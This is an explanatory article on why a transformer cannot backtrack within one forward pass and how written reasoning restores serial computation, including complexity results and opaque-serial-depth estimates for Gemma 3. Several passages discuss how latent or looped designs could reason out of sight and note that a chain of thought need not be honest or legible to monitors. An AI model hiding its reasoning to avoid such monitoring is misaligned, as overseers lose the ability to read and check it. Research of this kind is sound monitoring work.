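# Why a language model cannot backtrack within a single forward pass, and what written reasoning and tools add

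## What a forward pass does, and what trying again requires

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. To choose each token, the network runs once from input to output through a fixed number of processing stages called layers, and this run is called a forward pass. Backtracking means abandoning a choice that has failed, restoring the situation before that choice, and trying another option. People and ordinary computer programs can do this for as long as a problem takes, but a single forward pass has no general way to do it. A model can recover much of this ability by writing out intermediate steps before its answer, known as a chain of thought. This dependence on writing matters for safety because people can read what a model writes far more easily than they can interpret what happens inside a forward pass.

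### A puzzle worked by hand

Take the numbers 96, 11, 78 and 22. Using each of them once, with addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, make 16.

A reasonable start is 96 − 78 = 18, since 18 is close to the target of 16. That leaves 18, 11 and 22. The next step might be 22 − 11 = 11, which leaves 18 and 11. Their sum is 29, their difference is 7, their product is 198, and dividing one by the other gives a fraction. None of these is 16, so the second step has to be undone, which restores the 11 and the 22. Dividing them instead gives 22 ÷ 11 = 2, and 18 − 2 = 16.

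This short search used five things. The solver kept a search state, which included the numbers in hand, the choices that led to them and the options still open. The solver then tested whether the last two numbers could make 16, undid a step to bring back 11 and 22, and kept a record of what had failed to avoid subtracting 11 from 22 again. Finally, the solver followed a stopping rule that depended on the puzzle, which was to stop when 16 turned up, however many steps that took.

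Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, offer a definition of search that fits this well. Starting from a problem x, the solver passes through a series of states:

s₁ = f₁(x), s₂ = f₂(s₁), …, sₖ = fₖ(sₖ₋₁)

The solver picks each step f based on the previous state. A test H(x, s) equals 1 when state s solves the problem, and the solver halts at the first k for which H(x, sₖ) = 1. The steps and their number k both depend on the input, so nobody can set them in advance.

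In the puzzle, k is 5. The available numbers go from {18, 11, 22} to {18, 11}, back to {18, 11, 22}, then to {18, 2} and finally {16}. The return to {18, 11, 22} shows why the state has to include the record of failures. If the state held only the numbers, it would be the same before and after the failure, and a solver that always makes the same choice in the same state would keep subtracting 11 from 22 forever.

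### Inside a forward pass

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a type of network that Google researchers introduced in 2017. The network first turns each token of the text into a list of numbers, called the hidden state for that token's position, which every layer revises. In each layer, attention heads bring in information from relevant earlier positions. Quanta Magazine's *How Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Helps Neural Networks Compute* gives an example in which the fourth and eighth words help most in predicting the tenth. A feedforward network then does the heavier arithmetic for all positions at the same time. After the last layer, the hidden state at the final position yields a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software picks a token, adds it to the end of the text and starts the next pass.

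Suppose that, in a single pass on the puzzle, the network has worked out 96 − 78 = 18 and 22 − 11 = 11 by layer 20, and layer 25 detects that 18 and 11 cannot make 16. (The layer numbers are invented.) A person would go back and redo the second step, but the network can't, because information moves only to later layers and later positions. Layer 26 may still have 11 and 22 available in its hidden state, but it can divide one by the other only if it learned to divide during training. Each layer has its own weights, the learned numbers that determine what it computes, so layer 26 may be unable to perform an operation that layer 20 can. If the second attempt also fails, a third needs more layers. After the last layer, the pass ends and the model outputs a token, whether or not it has found a way to make 16.

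A pass therefore has limited versions of three of the requirements. Hidden states can hold a search state, a layer can apply a test, and later layers can use the result as a record of failure. But a pass has no general way to undo a choice, because it cannot return to the point of choice and run the same layers again. It also has no stopping rule, since a hard puzzle gets the same number of layers as an easy one.

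Layers run in order during a forward pass, and a later layer can act on what an earlier one computed, so Nwadike and colleagues overstate the limitation when they write that a single pass has no notion of sequential steps. Their narrower claim is more accurate. A transformer can carry out a fixed sequence of operations in one pass, but it struggles to choose each operation based on the result of the previous one for an unbounded number of rounds.

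Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) point out in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* that in a transformer, the chain of thought is the only path from later layers to earlier ones. A result from the top of the network becomes a token, which enters at the bottom on the next pass. This path is narrow, because a token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries less than 17 bits of information, while a hidden state consists of thousands of numbers. But the model can use the path repeatedly, up to whatever length of text its memory allows. It can therefore keep working until it is ready to write its final answer, whereas it cannot choose when to stop within a single pass.

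Written reasoning gives a model only a limited way to undo a step, because a standard model cannot delete a token it has written. If it writes "22 − 11 = 11" and that attempt fails, it can only append a correction, such as a note that the attempt failed and that the available numbers are 18, 11 and 22 again. The failed attempt stays in the context for every later pass. This is a useful record of what didn't work, but the model then has to distinguish the current numbers from the abandoned ones.

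These are features of the standard design. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) describes several alternatives. Edit-based models such as the Levenshtein Transformer (2019) insert and delete tokens, so they can undo earlier output. A looped transformer runs the same block of layers several times, so it can reuse an operation without learning it twice. Latent-reasoning models such as Meta's COCONUT feed a hidden state back into the bottom of the network in place of a token, so results from late layers reach early layers without being written down. Given enough rounds, such a model could in principle backtrack silently.

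Outsiders can't easily tell how far the leading companies have moved in that direction. Some reporting suggests that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, loops its layers. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said that the depth of computation in the company's frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues think a two- or threefold increase over OpenAI's previous best models is possible. They find that depth has grown slowly in recent years among models whose weights anyone can download, while developers have focused on longer written reasoning.

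### Three claims about the limit

Discussions of this limit tend to mix up three claims, only one of which is true.

A forward pass can represent alternatives. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) tested this on path-finding problems with more than one correct branch, comparing how much information a model's hidden states carried about a correct branch it did not choose with how much they carried about an unrelated decoy. In a model with ordinary next-token training, the hidden states carried 7.6 times as much information about the unchosen branch as about the decoy on short problems. On long problems, the ratio fell to 1.45 and accuracy fell from 92% to 60%. These results do not prove that the network uses the information about the unchosen branch.

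A forward pass can also compare alternatives. The number puzzle allows 1,152 different sequences of three steps, if subtraction and division always run from the larger number to the smaller (24 choices for the first step, 12 for the second, 4 for the third). A wide enough network could work out all of them in parallel, since each is only three arithmetic operations deep. It would then need to pick the best. Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain that finding the maximum of n numbers takes a tree of pairwise comparisons about log₂ n levels deep, which for 1,152 candidates means 11 levels. Such a network would solve the puzzle without backtracking, though this doesn't show that training would ever produce one. The computation required also grows quickly, since six starting numbers allow 2,764,800 sequences.

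A forward pass cannot repeat an operation as many times as a problem demands. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe the transformer as capable of vast parallel computation but only limited serial computation, except when it uses a chain of thought. Parallel computation can replace backtracking when there are few enough options to lay out at once. It helps much less when each step depends on a long series of earlier ones, and complexity theorists have turned that intuition into formal limits on networks of fixed depth. Those limits apply to solving every case of a problem perfectly. Daniel Hsu, a researcher at Columbia University, told Quanta Magazine that "there might be special cases of the problem that it could handle just fine."

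### How people search

Psychologists have studied human backtracking by asking people to think aloud. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon built a theory of problem-solving from recordings of people doing this, along with computer programs meant to reproduce them. Their *Human Problem Solving* describes the solver as moving among states of knowledge. At any state, a person can apply an operation and go on, or return to an earlier state. People move through states one at a time, at roughly ten a minute. Their short-term memory holds about seven symbols, and storing one more symbol in long-term memory takes 5 to 10 seconds.

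With equipment like that, it is best to avoid dead ends. One of the puzzles in the study was DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, in which each letter stands for a digit and D is 5. The other nine digits can be assigned in 362,880 ways, and a person trying five a minute would need more than a month to try them all. Many people finish in ten minutes. They start with the column that has the fewest unknowns, fill in what follows from it, and hardly have to guess. Simon and Newell report that when people have the current state in front of them on paper, they usually continue from there and back up "only when they find themselves in serious trouble."

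Chess players get less help of this kind, and they often return to moves they had set aside. Between 1938 and 1943, the Dutch psychologist and chess player Adriaan de Groot recorded players, including grandmasters and two world champions, as they chose a move in unfamiliar positions. De Groot (1978) analysed 46 of these sessions statistically in *Thought and Choice in Chess*. A player typically thought for about a quarter of an hour and made around nine fresh starts on only four or five different moves. In 29 of the sessions, the player left a move for another and later came back to it. One master, in a difficult position, made 21 starts on seven moves in half an hour.

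De Groot called this pattern progressive deepening. A player looks at a move briefly, puts it aside, and later returns to follow it further or check more replies. Players therefore often drop a move only provisionally. Chess has no test as clear as whether two numbers make 16. Players judge a move against what they hope to get out of the position, and they lower that hope if no move meets it. Not everyone searches this way. One of the weaker players spent 28 minutes on nine moves without going back to any of them, and de Groot attributed such behavior to poor organization of thought.

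Two decades later, Newell and Simon (1964), in *An Example of Human Chess Play in Light of Chess Playing Programs*, gave one of de Groot's positions to a college chess player and taped him. In almost 17 minutes, he considered 64 positions and started 23 lines of play from eight first moves. After nearly every line, he went all the way back to the position on the board.

That differs from the number puzzle, where the solver undid a single step, and from the usual search methods in computer programs. Depth-first search backs up one move at a time and has to store the whole line that led to the current position. Breadth-first search examines every option at one level before going deeper, and has to store them all. The chess player needed only a summary of how each first move had turned out, because the board in front of him still showed the starting position. Similarly, when a language model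 writes out its reasoning, the original problem stays at the top of the text, where every pass can use it.

The closest human counterpart to the number puzzle is the Game of 24, in which players combine four numbers to make 24. In *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had 640 people play it while thinking aloud, with three minutes for each puzzle. A language model turned the transcripts into maps of each person's search. Its maps matched those of human coders somewhat less closely than the coders' maps matched each other, so the counts of operations are less precise than the success rates. People who failed had tried more operations than people who succeeded. Participants solved 20% of the puzzles that required division, against 59% of the rest. Of those who got a division puzzle wrong, 47% had never tried dividing, and being willing to backtrack does little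 good if the right operation never comes to mind.

### What to compare with what

People work through a long sum step by step rather than "stare at it and then write down the answer," the Harvard researcher Eran Malach told Quanta Magazine. So it is a little unfair to compare one forward pass with a person who has pencil, paper and ten minutes. A person who gets only a single glance at a problem does not backtrack either. Simon and Newell estimated that the elementary processes of thought take tens or hundreds of milliseconds each, so at most a few dozen fit in half a second.

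A person can take in a lot at a glance. In de Groot's perception tests, grandmasters who saw a chess position for a few seconds could reproduce it perfectly. A forward pass seems more like this kind of perception than like deliberation, though the comparison is loose because nobody has shown that one layer does about as much as one elementary mental process. It is fairer to compare a person who deliberates to a model that writes a chain of thought, and a person with a notebook and calculator to a model with stored notes and tools.

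One difference still remains, which is that people can search without speaking. Wurgaft and colleagues had a control group of 60 people whom they did not ask to think aloud. This group solved 53% of their puzzles, compared with 49% for people who thought aloud on the same puzzles, a gap just short of statistical significance. The control group was also quicker, averaging 118 seconds against 125. When people think aloud, then, they are describing a search that would go on anyway. In a standard transformer, the written steps carry the search from one pass to the next, and a model that has to answer immediately gets only one pass for each token of the answer.

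The computation in a single forward pass may be enough for more than one would expect. In September 2026 the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt wrote that Astra "looks like it can solve hard competition math problems entirely in its head," a remark quoted in Semafor's *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate* (2026). A person working in their head can think silently for as long as the problem needs, but the amount of computation a model can do in each pass depends on its design and does not grow when its first idea fails.

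## Tracking shuffled cups: what fixed depth rules out and written steps restore

Five cups, labelled A to E, stand in a row. Someone swaps the cups in positions 1 and 2, then 2 and 3, then 1 and 5, then 3 and 4. To find where each cup ends up, write down the row after every swap:

| Swap | Row afterwards |
|---|---|
| Start | A B C D E |
| 1 and 2 | B A C D E |
| 2 and 3 | B C A D E |
| 1 and 5 | E C A D B |
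| 3 and 4 | E C D A B |

Each row follows from the row above it and a single swap, so the thousandth step is as easy as the first. Finding the answer without writing anything is harder, because order matters. Reversing the order of the first two of the four swaps changes the final row to E A D B C, so counting how often each swap occurs is not enough.

The game has no dead ends, so it is simpler than search. It isolates one thing that search needs, keeping track of a state through a long series of changes. According to *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024), the same problem arises in following chess moves, evaluating code and tracking entities in a text.

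The swaps can also be combined in parallel. Any sequence of swaps amounts to one of the 120 possible rearrangements of five cups, and a table with 120 × 120 entries gives the result of doing one rearrangement after another. A machine with enough processors could combine neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. This takes 10 rounds for 1,000 swaps and about log₂ n rounds for n swaps. The number of rounds is far smaller than n, but it still grows with the length of the game, while a model's number of layers is fixed.

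### What a fixed number of layers can compute

Theorists compare a forward pass to a circuit, a network of logic gates that each turn some input bits into one output bit. The circuit's depth is the length of its longest path from input to output, and its size is the number of gates. The class TC0 contains the problems that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can solve using AND, OR, NOT and majority gates. A majority gate outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1. Constant depth stays the same however long the input gets, and polynomial size grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length n, such as n³.

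In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) build on their earlier proof that a transformer answering immediately can solve only problems in TC0. The proof assumes a fixed number of layers and, for an input of length n, about log n bits of precision for each number inside the network, which is enough to store a position or a count. Each layer consists of sums, products and comparisons, which a threshold circuit of constant depth can compute for every position at once. Stacking a fixed number of layers makes the circuit deeper, but its depth is still constant.

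Lower precision tightens the limit. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that if the number of bits of precision stays constant as the input grows, a forward pass can solve only problems in AC0, the class without majority gates. These circuits cannot even determine whether a long string contains an odd or even number of ones.

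TC0 is quite powerful. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) points out that it includes counting, sorting, multiplication and division. People do most of these step by step, so a task that feels sequential to a person may not need many sequential steps.

### Why five cups are probably too many

The pairwise method shows that the cup problem belongs to NC1, the class of problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve with depth proportional to log n. Everything in TC0 is also in NC1. In 1989 the computer scientist David Barrington proved that tracking five shuffled objects is complete for NC1, meaning that every other problem in the class can be converted into this one.

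Shuffling cups can compute the logical AND of two conditions, x and y. The shuffler swaps positions 1 and 2 if x is true, then swaps positions 2 and 3 if y is true, and then repeats both steps. If only one condition is true, its swap happens twice and cancels out. If both are true, A B C becomes C A B. The cups therefore end up out of place only if x and y are both true.

Larger formulas require nesting this trick, so that the result of one round serves as an instruction in the next. With three cups the trick works only once, because it produces rotations, and the order of rotations of three cups doesn't matter, so a second round cancels out. Four cups allow two levels, and five is the smallest number that allows unlimited nesting. Each level makes the list of shuffles about four times as long, so a circuit of depth log n needs a list of only polynomial length.

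If a constant-depth circuit could track five cups through any number of shuffles, it could solve everything in NC1, and TC0 and NC1 would be the same class. Complexity theorists widely believe the two classes differ, but nobody has proved it. The same implication holds for the fairground version, in which the cups look identical and the player has to watch them move. *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?* (2026) proves that tracking identical cups on video is in NC1 and contains the five-object problem.

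### What this leaves open for short games

The argument thus depends on an unproved conjecture. It also concerns a model of fixed size that must answer correctly on every input, however long, so it implies nothing about whether a particular model can follow, say, 20 shuffles. For any single length, as He and colleagues note, a large enough circuit can store all the answers.

In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) studied regular languages, which are problems that a machine with a fixed number of states can solve by reading the input once. The cup game is one of them, with 120 states. They proved that 32 layers are enough for inputs of up to 107 symbols, and 80 layers for up to about 440,000. Each doubling of the input length requires roughly four more layers. Fixed depth therefore rules out very few of the cup questions anyone would ask an 80-layer model.

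These results concern what a model could do with the right weights, which training may not find. He and colleagues trained small transformers on shuffles of five objects, giving them the correct running result at every position during training. Without a chain of thought, a 2-layer model kept track for about 8 shuffles, a 4-layer model for about 30 and an 8-layer model for about 110. Each model lost track beyond its limit, however long the input was. The number of shuffles they could track grew faster than the number of layers, which suggests that they combined shuffles partly in parallel.

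### A limit that needs no conjecture

Proving the conjecture would remove one of the gaps, but current methods are far from proving it. The best known lower bounds for threshold circuits show only that some problems need slightly more than n wires, while simulating a single attention layer already takes about n². Chen, Peng and Wu (2024) got around this in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* by using the fact that each position in a standard language model can draw only on earlier positions.

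The task is a chain of lookups. The prompt contains L tables, a starting value and a query. The model looks up the starting value in the first table, then uses the result and part of the query to look up an entry in the second table, and so on up to the last. The tables appear in reverse order, so the network processes the one needed last before it has the information that determines which entry to use.

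Chen and colleagues treated each layer as a round of communication in which every position can collect only a limited number of bits from earlier ones. They showed that after L rounds, many different versions of the last table still look the same to the position that has to answer, even though they lead to different answers. A transformer with L layers therefore fails at L lookups whenever

H · d · p ≤ n^(2^(−4L))

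where H is the number of attention heads in a layer, d is the dimension of each head, p is the precision in bits and n is the length of the prompt. A small model with L + 1 layers can do the task, and so can a small model with one layer that writes L steps. This was the first proof, without any conjecture, that written steps let a transformer do something it otherwise could not do at the same size.

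The theorem applies to Qwen-2.5-7B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, only at input lengths far beyond practical use. The model has 28 layers of 28 heads, each of dimension 128, and typically runs at 16 bits, so H · d · p is 57,344. The theorem applies once n reaches 57,344 raised to the power 2¹¹². *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (Kurtulush, 2026) puts this at about 10^(10^34.4) tokens, a number with more than 10³⁴ digits. Even a one-layer model of the same width would need a prompt of about 10⁷⁶ tokens. *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (2026) extends the proof to models that mix ordinary attention with a cheaper kind, but the input lengths it uses grow just as fast with the number of layers.

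The theorem therefore never limits real models in practice, and it can't explain why they do better on some tasks when they write out their reasoning. Kurtulush found that Qwen-2.5-7B solved 23% of a set of grade-school word problems when it had to answer directly and 91% with a chain of thought. On MMLU, a broad test that consists largely of factual questions, its score rose only from 74% to 79%.

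### How much power written steps add

In their 2023 paper, Merrill and Sabharwal measured what a transformer gains from a given number of written steps. The answer depends on how that number grows with the length of the input, n:

| Written steps | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| About log n | At most the problems that a computer can solve with about log n bits of working memory |
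| About n | All regular languages, including the cup game |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

The last row describes the class P, which covers most of the problems people regard as efficiently solvable. One half of the proof shows that a transformer can imitate a Turing machine, an idealized computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, at a rate of one machine step per token. Each token records what the machine wrote and which way it moved. To find the symbol at the current place on the tape, an attention head finds the most recent token that recorded a write there. The text is thus a log of changes from which the model can recover the current state, and the machine can undo a step by adding another entry.

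The other half is simpler. An ordinary computer can run a forward pass in polynomial time, so it can also run polynomially many passes in polynomial time. The computer can therefore solve, in polynomial time, any problem that a transformer can solve by writing polynomially many tokens.

Li and colleagues reached a similar result using circuits. They proved that a transformer with T written steps can compute anything that a circuit with T gates can. The model writes one gate's output at each step, and each gate needs only a few earlier outputs. They also trained models on tasks that appear to require serial work, including shuffles of five objects. Models with only a few layers succeeded when they used a chain of thought, but without one, models either needed many layers or failed.

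A model can still make mistakes in its written record. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026) tested ten models on five documents that each described 1,000 room swaps. Using written reasoning alone, three models solved all five documents, but five models solved at most one. A language model usually reads a single event correctly, but over 1,000 events, an error rate of one in a thousand would spoil most attempts.

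### A model without its chain

If written steps add computing power, taking away their content should remove that power. He et al. made this idea precise in September 2026 by defining a task's ceiling as the best accuracy that constant-depth circuits of polynomial size can reach on it, averaged over random inputs. This is a stronger kind of limit than the basic TC0 argument gives, which guarantees only that a model will fail on some input.

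The main example uses the 60 rearrangements of five objects that take an even number of swaps. If TC0 and NC1 differ, a fixed-depth circuit tracking a long sequence of these moves can't do noticeably better than guessing, which is right 1 time in 60. The proof converts any game into a random-looking one. Between each pair of moves it inserts a random shuffle and then its reverse, merging the shuffle into the move before and the reverse into the move after. With a random shuffle added at either end too, every move looks random, but anyone who knows the two end shuffles can recover the original answer. A circuit that did noticeably better than chance on random games could therefore solve any game by answering many randomized copies and comparing the results. If all 120 rearrangements are allowed, a circuit can tell whether the total number of swaps is odd or even, which doubles its chances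 from 1 in 120 to 1 in 60.

He and colleagues prove that, on such tasks, accuracy falls to the ceiling or below when a model's chain of thought is replaced with text that doesn't depend on it, such as a copy of the question or filler tokens (tokens with no useful content). Filler gives the model more positions to compute at, but no more layers. They also prove that no constant-depth computation can produce, even approximately, a chain that lifts accuracy above the ceiling, so the tokens in such a chain have to build on one another. Their third result is that a single pass is enough to read the answer off the completed chain. The results hold however the model was trained, and they cover models that pass hidden states forward for a constant number of rounds.

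The small transformers behaved as predicted. With a chain, they tracked up to 128 shuffles with perfect accuracy. When filler, random tokens or a fixed template replaced the chain, they scored between 1.5% and 1.9%, against 1.7% for guessing. Models trained further with reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer scored 71% to 80% with their chain and again fell to chance without it.

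The evidence from larger models is harder to interpret. He and colleagues gave Qwen3 models a verbal version of the task, in which an object could be in any of 60 orientations. The largest model, with 32 billion parameters, solved 62% of cases with four rotations when it could write a full chain, and no model got above 3% without one. But the models did just as badly on two easier sets of rearrangements, which constant-depth circuits can solve every time. The 2-layer model also handled more than four steps. These failures must come mostly from what the models had learned to do in one pass, and have little to do with the fixed-depth ceiling.

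The same caution applies to mathematics, where nobody knows how accurate a model could be without written steps. Replacing the chain with filler lowered the accuracy of four open-weight models by 52 to 60 percentage points on MATH-500, a set of competition-style problems. Shuffling the chain's sentences changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points, probably because one of them still contained the answer. Shuffling individual tokens hurt accuracy as much as deleting the whole chain. He and colleagues conclude that the models solve the remaining problems without any serial computation, which goes too far, since the layers of a single pass also run in series.

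These theorems are only partly reassuring for people who want to monitor AI systems by reading their reasoning. They show that a model needs the content of its chain of thought to solve a sufficiently serial task, but not that this content must be honest or even legible to a person.

### How long the chain has to be

Companies would like models to reason in fewer tokens, since each token adds time and expense, but some tasks limit how short the reasoning can be. In *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied a simplified transformer in which each attention head attends to exactly one position. They proved that this transformer needs a chain of thought at least proportional in length to N to decide whether a string of N bits contains an odd or even number of ones.

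The proof fixes some of the input bits so that the attention heads focus on them. Each hidden state then depends on only a few of the remaining bits. If the chain is short, the computation never uses some of those bits, even though flipping any one of them would change the correct answer. By similar arguments, multiplying two numbers, finding the median of a list and deciding whether one point in a network can be reached from another all need chains at least proportional to the length of the input. With filler in place of real steps, the odd-or-even task would need a chain longer than any polynomial in N.

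Amiri and colleagues also trained ordinary small transformers on strings of up to 500 bits. The models could skip some steps, but they succeeded only when they wrote down at least about every third running result.

*Reasoning about Reasoning* (Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues, 2026) uses a different simplification, in which only a fixed amount of information can pass from any earlier part of the text to the rest while the model produces a token. Under that restriction, even deciding whether a string has more ones than zeros takes a number of tokens proportional to the string's length. In tests on this task and two others, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 used more reasoning as the input grew, roughly in proportion to its length, and performed substantially worse when its reasoning budget was too small.

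However, a single majority gate can compare the ones and zeros, so this task is among the simplest in TC0. The two theories give different results because one allows enough precision to count the whole input and the other does not. The lower bounds hold only within their simplified models, and Amiri and colleagues leave open whether a more realistic transformer could learn much shorter chains. Some tasks may not need a chain as long as the input. For a sequence of lookups, Tomlinson and colleagues found that the number of tokens needs to grow only with the number of lookups. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024) gives a lower bound for repeated lookups that is proportional to the square root of the input length, but only for transformers with one layer.

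### What this means for backtracking

A transformer that writes out intermediate steps can imitate any computer program, including one that backtracks. If it writes one token per search step, it needs at least as many tokens as the search has steps. A puzzle with 40 yes-or-no choices has about 1.1 trillion possible combinations. Good rules for spotting dead ends early can eliminate most of them, but writing does not reduce the number that remain.

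There may be no way to keep the search short for the hardest puzzles. Many problems that call for backtracking, including Sudoku on grids of any size, are NP-hard, so a fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are easy to check. Tomlinson and colleagues point out that NP-hard problems have no chains of polynomial length unless P = NP, which would mean that all those easily checked problems are also easy to solve. Running a transformer is itself an algorithm, so a short chain would be a fast method. Most researchers believe that P and NP differ. The best known methods for many of these problems take exponential time in the worst case, although many individual puzzles are easy.

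Storing a search in writing also takes a lot of space. A depth-first program overwrites its failed choices, so it can run for billions of steps in very little memory. Unless other software removes them, a language model's failed attempts stay in its text, and the model will run out of context long before such a program runs out of memory.

Nesting may be another obstacle. To backtrack properly, a solver has to return to the most recent choice that still has untried options, which is like finding the opening bracket that matches a closing one in a long expression. *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses this comparison to derive a minimum error rate for search trees much deeper than the model's number of layers. The result assumes that the number of layers limits the depth of nesting a single pass can handle. Chen and colleagues note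 that ordinary two-layer transformers can match nested brackets, so the assumption does not hold for every transformer in principle.

It may still describe how trained models behave. When Zhang and colleagues gave eight open-weight models tool calls nested eight levels deep, the models got between 1% and 15% right. Handling one level per call raised this to between 43% and 99%. A model can apply the same remedy within a chain of thought by writing out the current state and the remaining options every time it backtracks, as the player with the cups writes out the whole row. The next pass then doesn't have to work them out from everything that came before.

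## Gemma 3: counting the serial steps in one pass

The theorems about shuffled cups require only that a model's depth stay the same as the input grows, and they give no figure for it. In March 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind calculated one for Gemma 3, Google's family of open-weight models. They wanted to know how much a model can work out, one step after another, before it has to produce something a person can read.

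Counting layers gives only a rough count of the serial steps. An attention layer does more in sequence than a plain multiplication by weights, and it is unclear whether the small rescaling operations inside a layer should count as layers too. Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead break the network into elementary operations and count those on the longest path.

### The counting rules

Two kinds of operation add 1 to the depth. One combines two numbers, for example by adding them, multiplying them or taking the larger. The other applies a simple function to a single number, such as a square root or a rule that turns negative values into zero. Operations done in parallel count only once. Summing n numbers takes a tree of pairwise additions, which has a depth of log₂ n, rounded up.

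Their example is a small network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output:

| Part of the network | Operations in sequence | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | Multiply the input by a weight, set negatives to zero | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Second hidden layer | Multiply four values by weights, add the products, set negatives to zero | 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 |
| Output | Multiply four values by weights, add the products | 1 + 2 = 3 |
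| Total | | 9 |

The network performs 47 operations altogether, but no chain of operations that depend on one another is longer than nine.

For a language model, Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat every token as a readable point. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path from one readable point to the next. More exactly, if f is the function that computes a token from the tokens before it, then

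depth(f) = the smallest possible value, over all circuits C that compute f, of the longest path in C

The size of the circuits can grow only polynomially with the number of parameters in the model. Otherwise a circuit could store every answer in a giant lookup table, which would make a long computation look shallow.

### From nine to 11,662

The smallest model they analysed, Gemma 3 1B, has 26 layers. In 22 of them, attention covers only the most recent 512 tokens, and each of these layers has a depth of 169. Attention accounts for 71 of those steps and the feedforward network for 28. Another 68 come from four rounds of normalization, which rescales the hidden state to keep its numbers in a workable range, and the last 2 add the results back into the hidden state. The other four layers attend to the whole text, so their depth depends on its length in tokens, T. Looking up the input token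 and producing the output token add 48 more:

22 × 169 + 4 × (151 + 2·log₂ T) + 48 = 4,370 + 8·log₂ T

At the model's maximum length of 32,768 tokens, log₂ T is 15 and the total is 4,490. The same method gives these upper bounds for the whole family:

| Model | Layers | Depth for T tokens | Depth at maximum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,370 + 8·log₂ T | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,036 + 10·log₂ T | 6,206 |
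| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,482 + 16·log₂ T | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,322 + 20·log₂ T | 11,662 |

The largest model has about 27 times as many parameters as the smallest but is only 2.6 times as deep. Doubling the length of its text adds just 20 steps. All four models have between 170 and 190 steps per layer, so for ordinary transformers the step count adds little information beyond the number of layers. Sheffield and colleagues likewise found that their version of the measure closely follows layer count across most open-weight models. The step count is more useful for comparing designs in which "layer" means different things.

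### Why 11,662 steps are not 11,662 thoughts

A step in this count is a single operation on one or two numbers inside the network. In the Gemma 3 1B layer described above, 82 of the 169 steps are normalization, including those inside attention. A person working on the number puzzle would call 22 ÷ 11 = 2 one step. A network represents 22 as a pattern across many numbers, and even if it could do the division in a single layer, that would take more than a hundred of the steps counted here. Nobody has a reliable way to convert human steps into network steps.

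The figures are also upper bounds. Finding the shallowest circuit for a large network is probably intractable, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues measured the circuit that the network's design implies, and a shallower one may exist. They also wrote a program that counts the steps automatically in seconds. It gives 5,728 for Gemma 3 1B, 28% more than the hand calculation, because it misses simplifications that a person would notice.

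Even an exact figure would show only how much depth a model has available, and training may leave much of it unused. In *Beyond Memorization*, Rodkin, Orel and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on rows of 20 cells, each either on or off. A hidden rule determined each cell's next state from its current state and those of the two nearest cells on each side. The model saw a series of rows and had to infer the rule, then predict a later row without writing down the ones in between. None of the test rules had appeared in training.

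A four-layer model got 95% of rows right when predicting one step ahead, but only 40% at two steps and less than 25% at three or four. Rodkin and colleagues estimate that four layers could in principle handle two or three steps. Adding layers helped until there were about six, but widening the network did little.

### Are mixture-of-experts models shallower?

In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many feedforward networks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that such models are likely to have less serial depth than ordinary ones. They base this on a single comparison, in which the automatic calculator gave a serial depth of 4,096 for a mixture-of-experts design that uses 11 billion parameters per token and 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B.

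However, the first design had 28 layers and a text of 512 tokens, while Gemma had 48 layers and a text of 128,000 tokens. The difference in layers explains roughly two-thirds of the gap, since scaling Gemma's figure down to 28 layers gives about 6,600 steps. Text length matters much less. According to the hand calculation, cutting Gemma's text to 512 tokens would remove only 128 steps from the layers that attend to the whole text. The rest of the gap could come from details such as how often each layer normalizes.

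The conclusion may still be right in practice, because experts run in parallel and developers can use them to make a model larger without adding layers. But that would result from how developers choose to allocate parameters. A mixture-of-experts model with as many layers as Gemma 3 27B could be about as deep.

### Letting results return without writing them

An opaque path can return to earlier layers in looped and hidden-state models, and it can continue through the same layer from one token to the next in recurrent networks. In the table below, L is the number of layers, D is the number of values in a hidden state and T is the length of the text. The formulas omit constant factors.

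| Design | What returns without becoming text | Opaque serial depth |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | Nothing | L·(log T + log D) |
| Recurrent network | A layer's memory, passed on to the same layer at the next token | (L + T)·log D |
| Looped transformer with r rounds | The output of the layers, fed back into the same layers | r·L·(log T + log D) |
| Hidden-state chain of K steps | The final hidden state, fed back in place of a token | K·L·(log T + log D) |

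Brown-Cohen and colleagues derive all of these formulas except the one for the looped transformer. That one follows from the same rules because each round counts as another set of layers. If only some layers loop, only those count r times.

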